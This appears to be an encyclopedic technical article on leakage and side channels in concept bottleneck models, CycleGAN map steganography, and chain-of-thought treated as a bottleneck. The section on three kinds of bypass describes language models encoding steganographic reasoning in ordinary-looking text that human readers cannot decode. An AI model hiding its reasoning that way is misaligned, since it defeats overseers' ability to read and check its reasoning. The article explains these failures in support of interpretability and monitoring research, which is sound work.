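# Information leakage and side channels that bypass an explicit causal bottleneck

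## What is an explicit bottleneck, and what counts as bypassing it?

An explicit bottleneck is an intermediate stage in a machine-learning model that should carry everything the output depends on, in a form a person can inspect. In some models the stage is a list of variables that people can understand, called concepts, such as "has black wings" or "shows a bone spur". In a language model it may be the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Designers want such a stage because it gives them an account of the output that they can read, check and correct. That account is inaccurate if information reaches the output in some other way. Researchers call it leakage when a variable in the bottleneck carries information beyond its stated meaning and the output uses that information. A route that carries information from input to output outside the named variables is called a side channel, residual,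 bypass or sidepath.

An early and very visible case comes from image translation. CycleGAN is a type of network that learns to turn one sort of picture into another without seeing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One half, a network F, turns a photograph into a map, and the other half, a network G, turns a map into a photograph. Two further networks judge whether the generated pictures look like real photographs or real maps, and training pushes F and G to produce pictures that do. A round trip should also return the original, so the training loss penalises any difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)). The hope was that F would represent the photograph through the features a map shows, and that G would reconstruct the photograph from those features.

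The reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the generated maps. One photograph, which was not in the training data, showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map was solid grey there, yet the reconstruction had the dots in the right place. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried. When they raised the local contrast of the maps, fine variation appeared in regions that look empty. They then added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels in an ordinary image file, disturbed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varies slowly from pixel to pixel, had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the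 visible map.

The code emerged during training without anyone designing it. A single map fits a vast number of photographs, which differ in details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so a map with no hidden signal cannot determine its photograph. The loss still penalised any imperfect reconstruction, and neither training goal penalised a signal too faint to notice. F and G also trained together, and G became steadily more sensitive to tiny changes in its input, so smaller and smaller changes were enough to carry the information.

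G never had access to the photograph. Everything it used came through the map, so no connection in the network bypassed the bottleneck. The bottleneck failed only for someone who assumed the map contained only what they could see.

### The graph and its condition

The intended structure is a chain X → C → Y, where X is the input, C is the named variables and Y is the output. X must affect Y only through C, so anyone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from X.

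In information theory, the mutual information I(A;B) is how many fewer bits it takes to describe A when B is known. Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of photographs of four bird species. Stating a bird's species takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits. If two of the four species have black wings, learning whether a bird has black wings removes the need for one of those answers, so the mutual information between the concept "black wings" and the species is one bit.

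A vertical bar means "given", and the condition for the chain is

I(Y;X|C) = 0.

The condition I(Y;X|C) = 0 means that, given the named variables, the input adds no information about the output. The bird collection violates this condition. A clear photograph provides the two bits needed to identify the species, but the wing concept provides only one, so I(Y;X|C) is one bit. This subtraction follows the rule I(Y;C,X) − I(Y;C) = I(Y;X|C), which Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez use in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022).

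In the literature, Y can mean either the true label or the model's own output, and the condition means something different in each case. If Y is the true label, the condition is about the data and requires the concepts to contain everything in the input that bears on the label. Havasi and colleagues call this the Markovian assumption. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls it an implicit assumption that the concepts are complete, and argues that real collections of concepts rarely meet it because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. If Y is the model's output, the condition is about the model and requires its output to depend only on the concepts.

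A problem arises when the data violate the condition that the designer wants the model to satisfy. A model that classifies the four species using only the wing concept has to guess between two of them, so it is right half the time. Any extra information that bypasses the concept and helps distinguish those two raises its accuracy. Training therefore favors leakage, as it does for CycleGAN with the photographs and maps.

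### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design for images. A concept predictor g maps the input x to concept values, and a label predictor f maps those values to the final output, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, the designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that pulls each unit toward its assigned concept. Training requires examples with human annotations for every concept, but the trained model can process new inputs without them.

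Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. The first is to grade the severity of knee arthritis in 36,369 x-rays by way of 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second is to identify which of 200 bird species appears in each of 11,788 photographs by way of 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

What passes from g to f can take two forms. A hard concept is a 0 or a 1. A soft concept is a real number, usually the predicted probability that the concept is present; in the bird models of Koh and colleagues it was the logit, the raw score that a squashing function turns into a probability. There are also three ways to train the two parts:

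- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits f to the true concept values. The label predictor meets the outputs of g only after training is over.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the values that g actually produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j), where L_Y measures the error on the label, L_j the error on concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

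As λ approaches zero, the joint model turns into an ordinary network with no concepts at all. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Havasi and colleagues place leakage in soft models with sequential or joint training, since only there can f learn to exploit regularities in the outputs of g. Koh and colleagues reported these test errors, where the x-ray figure is a root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3:

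| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | no concept layer |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the x-rays. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points, and joint training recovered most of that loss. Koh and colleagues observe that the joint model can modify its concepts to suit the task. The table does not show whether the model learned more accurate concepts or encoded extra information in their values.

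The main attraction of the design is that a person can intervene by overwriting a concept's value and see how the output changes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one entry, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, since its label predictor had been trained on true values.

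Intervention acts on the model's computation, not on the disease. Correcting the model's entry for swelling can improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling only accompanies arthritis and doesn't cause it. When people call a bottleneck "causal", the relevant sense is usually this effect on the model's prediction.

In one of Koh and colleagues' experiments, however, a jointly trained x-ray model with a low weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when true concept values replaced its own. If f had used those entries as values of the concepts they were labeled with, correct values should have helped. Koh and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's concept values matching the true concepts less closely. That is compatible with leakage, but a label predictor may also do worse simply because corrected values are unlike those it was trained on.

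### Text in place of concepts

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, can be read the same way, with the question as the input, the text in place of the concepts, and the answer as the output. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the process faithful if the question influences the answer only through the text, or I(answer; question | text) = 0. No list of variables is fixed in advance here, so the stated meaning of the bottleneck is whatever a competent reader takes the words to mean.

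In a concept bottleneck model, f has no access to the image, whereas an ordinary language model conditions its answer on both the question and its reasoning. A direct path from question to answer is therefore always open, and whether a given model relies on its reasoning text is an empirical question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that this reliance grows with task difficulty. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the direct path by design. Their model writes a reasoning text of limited length, then must predict the answer from that text alone, without the question. The text then plays the same role as the concept layer or CycleGAN's map.

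### Three kinds of bypass

A named variable can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. In the bird collection, suppose the two black-winged species are crows and ravens, and the concept predictor outputs 0.91 for "black wings" whenever it sees a crow and 0.97 whenever it sees a raven. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but a label predictor that has learned this pattern can use the difference to tell the two birds apart. If the other two species get a similar pair of low values, this one concept delivers both bits. This fits Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of task leakage, because the value that the model passes on has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has. The example is contrived, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft values carry extra information even when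 the concept predictor trains without knowledge of the task.

Information can also bypass the concept variables when the label predictor receives some further function of the input alongside the concepts. The model then computes f(g(x), ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is any set of features without assigned names. Designers usually add such a side channel deliberately, to make up for an incomplete set of concepts. Koh and colleagues noted that a person can then no longer cleanly intervene on one concept, because the direct path may implicitly use the same concept. Espinosa Zarlenga classifies side channels as leakage, treating ψ(x) as a representation that all the concepts share. The distinction still matters for repairing a model, because a side channel is a visible part of the architecture that an engineer can measure, restrict or remove, while leakage inside a concept value uses the same connection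 as the concept itself. Chu and colleagues proposed to exploit this difference by giving CycleGAN's maps a fourth image channel for the surplus detail, so that training would be less likely to hide it in the picture.

Finally, readable text can carry a code, because many sentences would serve a reader equally well and the choice among them can record something that none of them states. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, use the term encoded reasoning for intermediate steps that a model stores in its text in a form human readers cannot understand. When the text also looks ordinary, so that readers cannot tell it holds a hidden message, the reasoning is steganographic. This is another form of leakage, in which the text carries information beyond its plain meaning, just as a concept's value can carry information beyond what the concept's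 name describes. It deserves separate treatment because text can hide information in many more places, and because the same model usually writes the text and uses it afterwards, much as F and G worked on the same maps. Viteri and colleagues concede that such a code could in principle defeat their design, since a powerful enough model could work out the answer before writing and store it in the text, or hide the whole question there. They argue that their training makes plain language the easier solution to find, partly because it penalises drift from the original model's way of writing.

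### A representation and its name

Leakage and hidden codes both come from the gap between a representation and how people interpret it. The architecture forces information through the representation, such as a vector of numbers, a grid of pixels, or a string of words. People then give the representation a name or a plain reading, and reason as though the information had passed through that name or reading instead.

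Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, state the gap precisely. Let c_j be a concept and z_j the component of the network that stands for it. Training rewards the network when c_j is recoverable from z_j, which makes z_j sufficient for the concept. Nothing in that objective requires z_j to be minimal, that is, to contain only the concept. In the worst case z_j could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. What a true bottleneck would need is

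I(Z_j;X|C_j) = 0,

which says that, for anyone who knows the true concept, the input has nothing further to tell about the component. The chain then runs from the input through the concept to the component. For the crows and ravens the condition fails, since two birds with the same concept value get different numbers. It is a demanding condition, and an honest mistake breaks it too: a model that misses black wings in poor light has a component that depends on the light.

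This explains why accuracy on the concepts is weak evidence against leakage. The concept predictor in the example is right every time if 0.91 and 0.97 are rounded to 1, yet it leaks a full bit. It also explains an awkward step in the interventions on birds. To set a concept to present, Koh and colleagues had to choose a logit to insert, and they used the 95th percentile of the training values, or the 5th percentile for an absent concept. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the concept alone does not determine the right number, because z_j may hold other information. Inserting a standard value sets the concept but also erases any other information in z_j.

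Text has the same gap, though it is less obvious. Wang and colleagues block their model from consulting the question directly while it produces the answer. But the model still uses internal states that it computed over the chain of thought while the question was in view, and these states can retain parts of the question that are not in the text. Someone reading only the text cannot see that content. Wang and colleagues count it as having passed through the chain of thought, and they test separately whether changing the visible text changes the answer. Viteri and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the question and computing fresh states from the text, so any extra information has to be in the words.

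## How can a concept's probability carry information about something else?

Havasi and colleagues explain leakage with a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs using two concepts, fur and tail. Both animals have both, so the classifier can tell them apart only if the concepts' probabilities encode the difference. The concept predictor does this by giving fur a slightly higher probability than tail for a cat, and a slightly lower one for a dog.

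Some invented numbers make the incentive clear. Suppose that half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that a concept predictor with no code would output 0.91 for both concepts on every picture. Joint training could move it to these values:

| Animal | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The standard loss for a yes-or-no concept is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Two outputs of 0.91 give a loss of −2 ln 0.91 = 0.18862 nats per picture. With the code, the outputs are 0.92 and 0.90, and the loss is −ln 0.92 − ln 0.90 = 0.18874 nats. The difference is only 0.00012 nats because raising one output reduces the loss almost as much as lowering the other increases it.

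Without the code, the label predictor can do no better than give each animal a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. With the code, it can multiply the difference between fur and tail by 500. This gives a score of +10 for a cat and −10 for a dog, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.99995 for the right animal. The code therefore lowers the label loss by about 0.69 nats and raises the concept loss by only 0.00012 nats.

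In joint training, this code lowers the total loss at any concept weight λ below about 5,700. A larger λ would not remove the incentive, because the model can narrow the gap between the two values. The added concept loss shrinks with the square of the gap, so a gap one-tenth as wide adds a hundredth as much, and the label predictor can compensate for the narrower gap with a larger multiplier.

Havasi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained joint models on the bird photographs at several values of λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy from 75.4% to 82.7%, while the share of photographs for which the model got all 112 concepts right barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.9%. At λ = 0.01 that share fell to 0.1%, but the model still named the right species 82.1% of the time. Getting every concept right is a strict test, because a model that is right on 94% of individual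 concepts would also score about 0.1% if its errors were independent.

Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 erases the code in the cat and dog example, because both animals become (1, 1) and the label predictor can do no better than chance. Intervening on a single concept can also reduce accuracy, even when the new value is correct. Suppose a person sees fur in the picture and sets that concept to 1. A cat is now (1, 0.90) and a dog is (1, 0.92). Fur exceeds tail in both cases, so the model labels every animal a cat, and its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 50%. On the real data, Havasi and colleagues found that soft models with sequential or joint training still mispredicted labels when given the true value of every concept.

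### What joint training adds

The cat and dog code arises because the label loss helps train the concept predictor, which happens only in joint training. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured how much difference this makes. They rebuilt the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues with a single concept in the bottleneck, once for each of the ten concepts, and compared each version with a model given that concept's true value.

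One clinical finding is a limited guide to the severity of arthritis, and models given the true value of a single concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Joint models that used a single learned concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the learned one. The learned value, meant to grade one feature of the knee, evidently contained much of what the network had learned about the overall grade.

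The errors of the sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the true-concept errors. Margeloiu and colleagues infer that nothing in training pushes these models to learn about the label before the concept layer, and suggest that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. But their own results hint at a problem. Although the sequential model's concept predictor had trained without the grades, the model had a lower error than the true concept on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other.

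Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output. In both joint and independent models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, and they doubt that existing saliency methods suit concept models. The bird data also allow another explanation, because every photograph of a species has the same concept annotations. A network could therefore recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the correct leg colour without relying on the leg.

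### Leakage without an incentive

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether the label loss is the only cause of leakage by training a concept predictor without task labels. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image.

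In one experiment, researchers trained a concept predictor on two concepts whose true values never varied, froze it, and trained a second network to predict parity from the two probabilities it produced. The true values would allow only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The concept predictor divides that space with a decision surface, with "4" on one side and "not 4" on the other, and its output depends on how far the point lies from the surface. Two images that are both plainly not 4s can lie at different distances and so get different probabilities of being a 4, such as 0.01 and 0.03. These probabilities preserve some information about where the images lie in the space, which a label predictor can use.

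*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points on a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters, and the labels from the lowest cluster to the highest are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing whether the concept is true leaves both labels equally likely. But a predictor that applies a sigmoid to each point's height gives the four centres values of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. These values differ between clusters, so the label is easy to recover from them. In the paper's experiment, accuracy was 49.5% with hard concepts (0 or 1) and 85.6% with soft ones (probabilities).

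A second dataset is closer to the missing-digit test because the concept is absent from every point. The predictor learns to put its dividing line beyond all the data, but the points can still be ranked by their distance from the line. Accuracy was 98.1% with soft values and 47.4% with hard values. Lockhart and colleagues also repeated the digit test with 3 and 4 as the absent digits, and accuracy was 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% with hard ones.

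Distance from "4" was related to parity because both correlated with the first principal component of the images, the single direction along which the images vary most. Mahinpei and colleagues found that position along this direction was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. Its correlation was −0.72 with the "is 4" output and −0.67 with the "is 5" output. The concept predictor had preserved part of a broad pattern in the images that parity happened to follow in this curated set of digits, but it had not learned parity as such. A label unrelated to the pattern might have leaked much less.

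The amount of leakage also depends on design choices that have nothing to do with the concepts. In a synthetic test by Mahinpei and colleagues, true concept values allowed 74.5% accuracy on the label and soft ones 95.9%. When they squashed the soft values into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. Soft concepts leaked even when they were defined by random planes through the data and had no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that even if a model predicts Parkinson's disease well from its learned value for "increased tremors", that does not establish that tremors and the disease go together in the data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) still finds leakage in several designs, where predicted concept values contain more information about the label than true ones do.

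More annotation of the concepts may not prevent leakage. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, trained a concept model only on 4s and 5s and then used its two values to classify the other digits as odd or even. The leakage score, which is twice the distance between the accuracy and one half, was about 28%, so the accuracy was about 64%. They argue that when annotated and unannotated properties are statistically related, a more accurate representation of the first conveys more about the second. Another of their tests suggests that leakage does not require such a relation. A concept model learned the shape, size and rotation of simple figures whose position barely varied, and its concept values later revealed position with a leakage score of 80%.

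To reduce leakage, Marconato and colleagues use a model that rejects images unlike its training data. It rejected about 85% of the test digits, and leakage fell to about 2%. But they gave every rejected image a random label, and random labels at that rate would by themselves cut a leakage score of 28% to about 4%. The method mostly keeps the model from using leaked information on unfamiliar images and does little to remove that information from the concept values.

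### A missing concept and two failed repairs

Mahinpei and colleagues also studied a more usual case than the digit experiment, in which the concepts are relevant to the task but one is missing. For each example, they drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, and computed seven input features from them, such as x + sin x and x² + y² + z². The three concepts are whether x, y and z are each positive, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are. They then trained a joint model with only the concepts for x and y.

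The true signs of x and y determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they differ, the label depends entirely on z, so accuracy from the true signs cannot exceed 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues mainly report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The highest AUC possible from the true signs is 0.875, and a network trained on them reached exactly that. The joint model, which in principle had only the same two concepts, reached 0.999.

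The other two values carried information about the missing sign, that of z. Each predicted its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. Since the three signs are independent, a value with information only about its own concept would have scored 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this inter-concept leakage, which occurs when the model's value for one concept has more mutual information with another concept than the two true concepts have with each other.

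An obvious fix is to give the surplus information its own unit. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third unit with no assigned concept, which could have carried the sign of z in place of the two named units. The named units still predicted that sign, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The extra unit helped a little, but even a joint model with labels for all three concepts scored 0.64 and 0.66 on the same test. The loss does not encourage moving information about z out of the named units, because the label predictor benefits from that information whichever unit carries it.

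The extra unit predicted the sign of z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, which Mahinpei and colleagues read as a failure to align consistently with the missing concept. The average is hard to interpret because an AUC near 0 means that a unit tracks the concept with its sign reversed, and no label had fixed this unit's sign. The wide spread suggests that the unit carried a good deal of information about z in some runs, but a person inspecting the model could not have known in advance what the unit meant.

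Another repair, concept whitening, tries to separate the concepts during training. It removes correlations between a network's internal dimensions and rotates them so that each chosen concept lines up with one dimension. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the digits 1 to 6, with the task of deciding whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is 1" and "is 2" and left "is 3" out. The trained model passed the three purity checks that the method's inventors had used. Yet a separate network given any one of the dimensions could identify any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy, well above the roughly 83% that always answering "no" would score if the six digits are equally common.

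Information got through in two ways. First, each dimension was a grid of values covering the image, but the purity checks reduced each grid to a single number, so they could miss information in how the values varied across the image. Second, one quantity can determine another even when the two are uncorrelated. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, u and u² have zero correlation, but u determines u².

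The 95% figure describes the information the dimensions contained, but the model may have used less of it because its final layer received only an average of each grid. That layer's weights were also misleading. The dimension for "is 1" had a weight of 0.874 and the one for "is 2" had 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the label.

### Do separate models learn the same code?

In the cat and dog example, a high fur value could just as well stand for dogs as for cats. If real codes were that arbitrary, two models trained separately would usually learn different ones. An engineer could then disrupt a code by connecting one model's concept predictor to another's label predictor.

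One researcher tried this informally on the bird photographs, using joint models that started from the same pretrained image network. Swapping parts between the models hardly affected accuracy, so the models had encoded their extra information in very similar ways. Much of it seemed to go into concepts that are almost always absent or almost always present, whose values otherwise carry little information. The similarity was weaker when the two models gave the concept loss different weights. Networks trained from scratch did not show the same similarity, but they were also far less accurate, so the comparison is uncertain. The geometric account of leakage offers a plausible explanation, because models that start with the same features will tend to place images at similar distances from each concept's decision surface.

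The same researcher then trained a single label predictor on values from two different concept predictors, to discourage it from relying on either one's code. This did no better than ordinary joint training. In the pairs tested, a small network could identify which concept predictor had produced a set of values between 82% and 98% of the time, so the label predictor could learn a separate code for each.

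## What happens when a model is given a path around its concepts, and is that a defect?

Designers add side channels because a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts leave out information the task needs. For example, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, used eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes", to describe Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as tops, and no concept separates them. A linear classifier given the true value of every concept was right 60% of the time, while an ordinary network reached 92.7%.

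A concept bottleneck model with soft values and joint training nevertheless reached 91.2% accuracy on the same eight concepts. It had no side channel, so the concept values must have carried the extra information. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced those values with the true ones, accuracy fell to about 60% because the replacement erased the leaked information.

A side channel gives the extra information its own route, so that a person can overwrite a concept without erasing anything else. But the information may not move there. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to their joint model, much of the extra information stayed in the named concepts. Other designs therefore change the training as well as the architecture.

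### Latent concepts with a switch

Havasi and colleagues place a set of latent concepts beside the named ones. A latent concept is 0 or 1, like a hard concept, but has no assigned meaning. Write c for the named concepts and z for the latent ones. The concept predictor estimates both from the image x, and the label predictor receives both. Training maximises

log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c,z)],

where E is an average over latent values drawn from p(z|x). The first term rewards correct named concepts. The second rewards a correct label, computed from the true named concepts and the sampled latent ones. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through a sampled value that jumps between 0 and 1, so Havasi and colleagues use an estimator called REINFORCE, which makes latent values more likely when they led to good predictions. To classify a new image, the model draws 200 samples of the concepts and averages the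 resulting predictions.

A second, much smaller network then learns to predict z from c alone. Havasi and colleagues call it the amortization network because it replaces a search through the whole dataset for images with the same named concepts. When the side channel is switched off, the model takes z from this network instead of from the image. The network supplies values typical of images with those named concepts, so the prediction depends on the image only through c.

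The same two modes yield an estimate of how much the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score,

C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x).

C is the number of bits that the named concepts provide about the label, divided by the number that the concepts and the image provide together. In the collection of four bird species, the wing concept provides one bit and a clear photograph provides two, so C = 1/2. Adding a concept that distinguishes the two species in each pair would raise C to 1.

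Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them from the model's predictions. They take the entropy of the label and add the average logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. They do this once with the side channel off, for the numerator, and once with it on, for the denominator. For the four birds, the entropy is two bits. With the channel off, the model gives the right species a probability of 1/2, whose base-2 logarithm is −1, so the numerator is 2 − 1 = 1. If the model is always certain and right with the channel on, the denominator is 2 and the score is again 1/2.

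The estimate depends on how well the side channel is trained. Suppose it is poorly trained, so that the model gives the right species a probability of only 0.8 and the other species with the same wings 0.2. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.32, so the denominator falls to 1.68 and the score rises to 0.60, even though the concepts are as incomplete as before.

Havasi and colleagues tested the design on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. In the hospital task, 22 concepts such as "severe fever" determine an early warning score between 0 and 15. The full set of concepts is complete in both tasks, so they withheld some groups of concepts and added 100 latent concepts for the birds and 20 for the patients. Accuracy matched that of a joint soft model trained on the same concepts when the side channel was on, and that of a hard model trained without one when it was off. They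 infer that the latent concepts carry precisely the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy is good evidence that the amounts of information are similar, but two models can reach the same accuracy with different information.

The completeness score rose towards 1 as the missing groups were restored. On the bird data, it reached 1 while accuracy from the true concepts was still rising. The proposed explanation is that some annotations describe features the photograph does not show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. A person who supplies such a concept gives the model information that is not in the photograph, even though the concept set already covered everything visible.

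### A model can use a channel it does not need

A model can ignore its concepts even when they form a complete set. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a linear label predictor whose only nonzero weight is on one side-channel unit. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the label, the amortization network can reproduce that unit from the concepts, and the completeness score is 1. But the prediction still comes entirely from an unnamed unit, and the weights don't show how the concepts matter.

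Their alternative, the Sidechannel Independence Score, measures how much the model's predictions depend on the side channel. They run the model once normally and once with the side channel cut off from the image, so that it carries either its average value over the training data or a fixed value learned for the purpose. The score is the share of test inputs for which the predicted class stays the same. To bound the score's sampling error, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For 1,000 test images, it gives a 95% interval of about 4.3 percentage points either side. Their worked example gives two points, which is too narrow.

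Debot and Marra tested several designs on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity faces, and on a task that involves adding two handwritten digits. On the faces, the model predicts whether a person is male, young or attractive from attributes such as blond hair, which do not fully determine the answer. On the addition task, the concepts identify both digits and so determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on both tasks. Even models with a flexible label predictor relied on the side channel for addition, where they did not need it.

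They then added a loss term that penalises any difference between the two runs' predictions. The flexible models learned to add digits from the concepts alone, without losing accuracy. Models with a linear label predictor had to give up either accuracy or independence from the channel.

A smaller case from Debot and Marra shows why. The label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor, which compares a weighted sum of the concepts with a threshold, cannot get all four combinations right. It can if the side channel supplies "first but not second" and "second but not first" as extra inputs. The two concepts already determine the label, so the side channel is making up for a predictor that is too simple to combine them. The completeness score cannot show this.

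On the faces, the penalty sometimes lowered accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also shifted the model's largest weights for predicting youth from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

The score needs a baseline. Suppose a model takes every answer from its side channel and calls 80% of faces young. With the channel fixed at an average value, it would probably call every face young. The two runs would agree on 80% of faces, even though the concepts influenced none of the answers. The score also doesn't detect leakage inside soft concept values, because those values are the same in both runs. Debot and Marra avoid that problem by using hard concepts and not training the concept predictor on the label loss.

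### Keeping the concepts out of the residual

Koh and colleagues pointed out that a side channel can undermine interventions if it repeats information the concepts already provide. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) compares three ways to prevent this. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues call the side channel a residual because it should hold only the information the concepts leave out.

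- Whitening transforms the concepts and the residual together so that no two components correlate.
- A correlation penalty adds the squared covariances between concepts and residual to the loss.
- A mutual-information penalty adds an estimate of how many bits the concepts and the residual share.

Whitening and the correlation penalty act only on linear relations, so nonlinear dependence, such as that between u and u², can remain. Mutual information is zero only when the concepts and the residual are independent, but in practice a second network has to estimate it.

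To see what each model relied on, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced its predicted concepts with the correct ones, then with those of another image chosen at random. In a separate test they randomised the residual. These are the accuracies on the bird photographs, with the full set of concepts:

| Model | No change | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
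| Untreated residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Whitening and the mutual-information penalty look equally good when the concepts are correct. With random concepts, the whitened model still classified 60% of the birds correctly, so its residual must have contained much of the information the concepts were meant to provide. With the mutual-information penalty, the figure was 19%, still well above the 2% for the model without a residual.

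The difference was larger on a task with incomplete concepts. CIFAR-100 contains pictures in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. Zabounidis and colleagues used the groups as concepts, so a model that knows only the correct group can reach just 20% accuracy. The model with an untreated residual reached 60%. Its accuracy rose to 72% when it was given the correct group and hardly changed, at 59%, when it was given a random one. The model trained with the mutual-information penalty also reached 60% at first, but it scored 83% with the correct group and 8% with a random one. A random group is correct one time in twenty, so a model that needs both the concept and the residual should score near 5%.

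The penalty forces a model to rely on its concepts, so it helps only if the concepts are good. The usual bird annotations come from a majority vote within each species. When Zabounidis and colleagues used the original, noisier annotations instead, the penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%. Supplying the correct concepts raised accuracy only to 75%, compared with 77% for the model trained without the penalty.

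Debot and Marra object that independence is the wrong target, because a residual can be fully independent of the concepts and still determine most predictions. Independence is also unnecessary in some models, which use the side channel to select which of several logical rules to apply to the concepts. If the concepts hold all the relevant information, that selection has to depend on them, and forcing the channel to be independent would make it random. The objection is sound for such designs, but it does not apply to the penalty's narrower purpose of stopping unnamed units from duplicating named ones.

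### Training without the channel some of the time

Kalampalikis and colleagues call their design CREAM. The designer first draws a graph of which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each class, and the network omits all other connections. The side channel contributes one number for each class. During training, a form of dropout switches off the whole channel with a set probability, so the label predictor must often predict from the concepts alone.

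On the eight clothing concepts, the model scored 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one, while concept accuracy stayed at 99.1%. The 57.1% is below the 60% possible from the true concepts alone, so the graph seems to have kept surplus information out of the concept values. When Kalampalikis and colleagues let every concept influence every class, accuracy without a side channel rose to between 68% and 90%, depending on the other constraints. The side channel also worked as intended, since its numbers varied most for classes the concepts cannot identify, such as shirts and ankle boots, and barely changed for classes they can identify, such as trousers and dresses.

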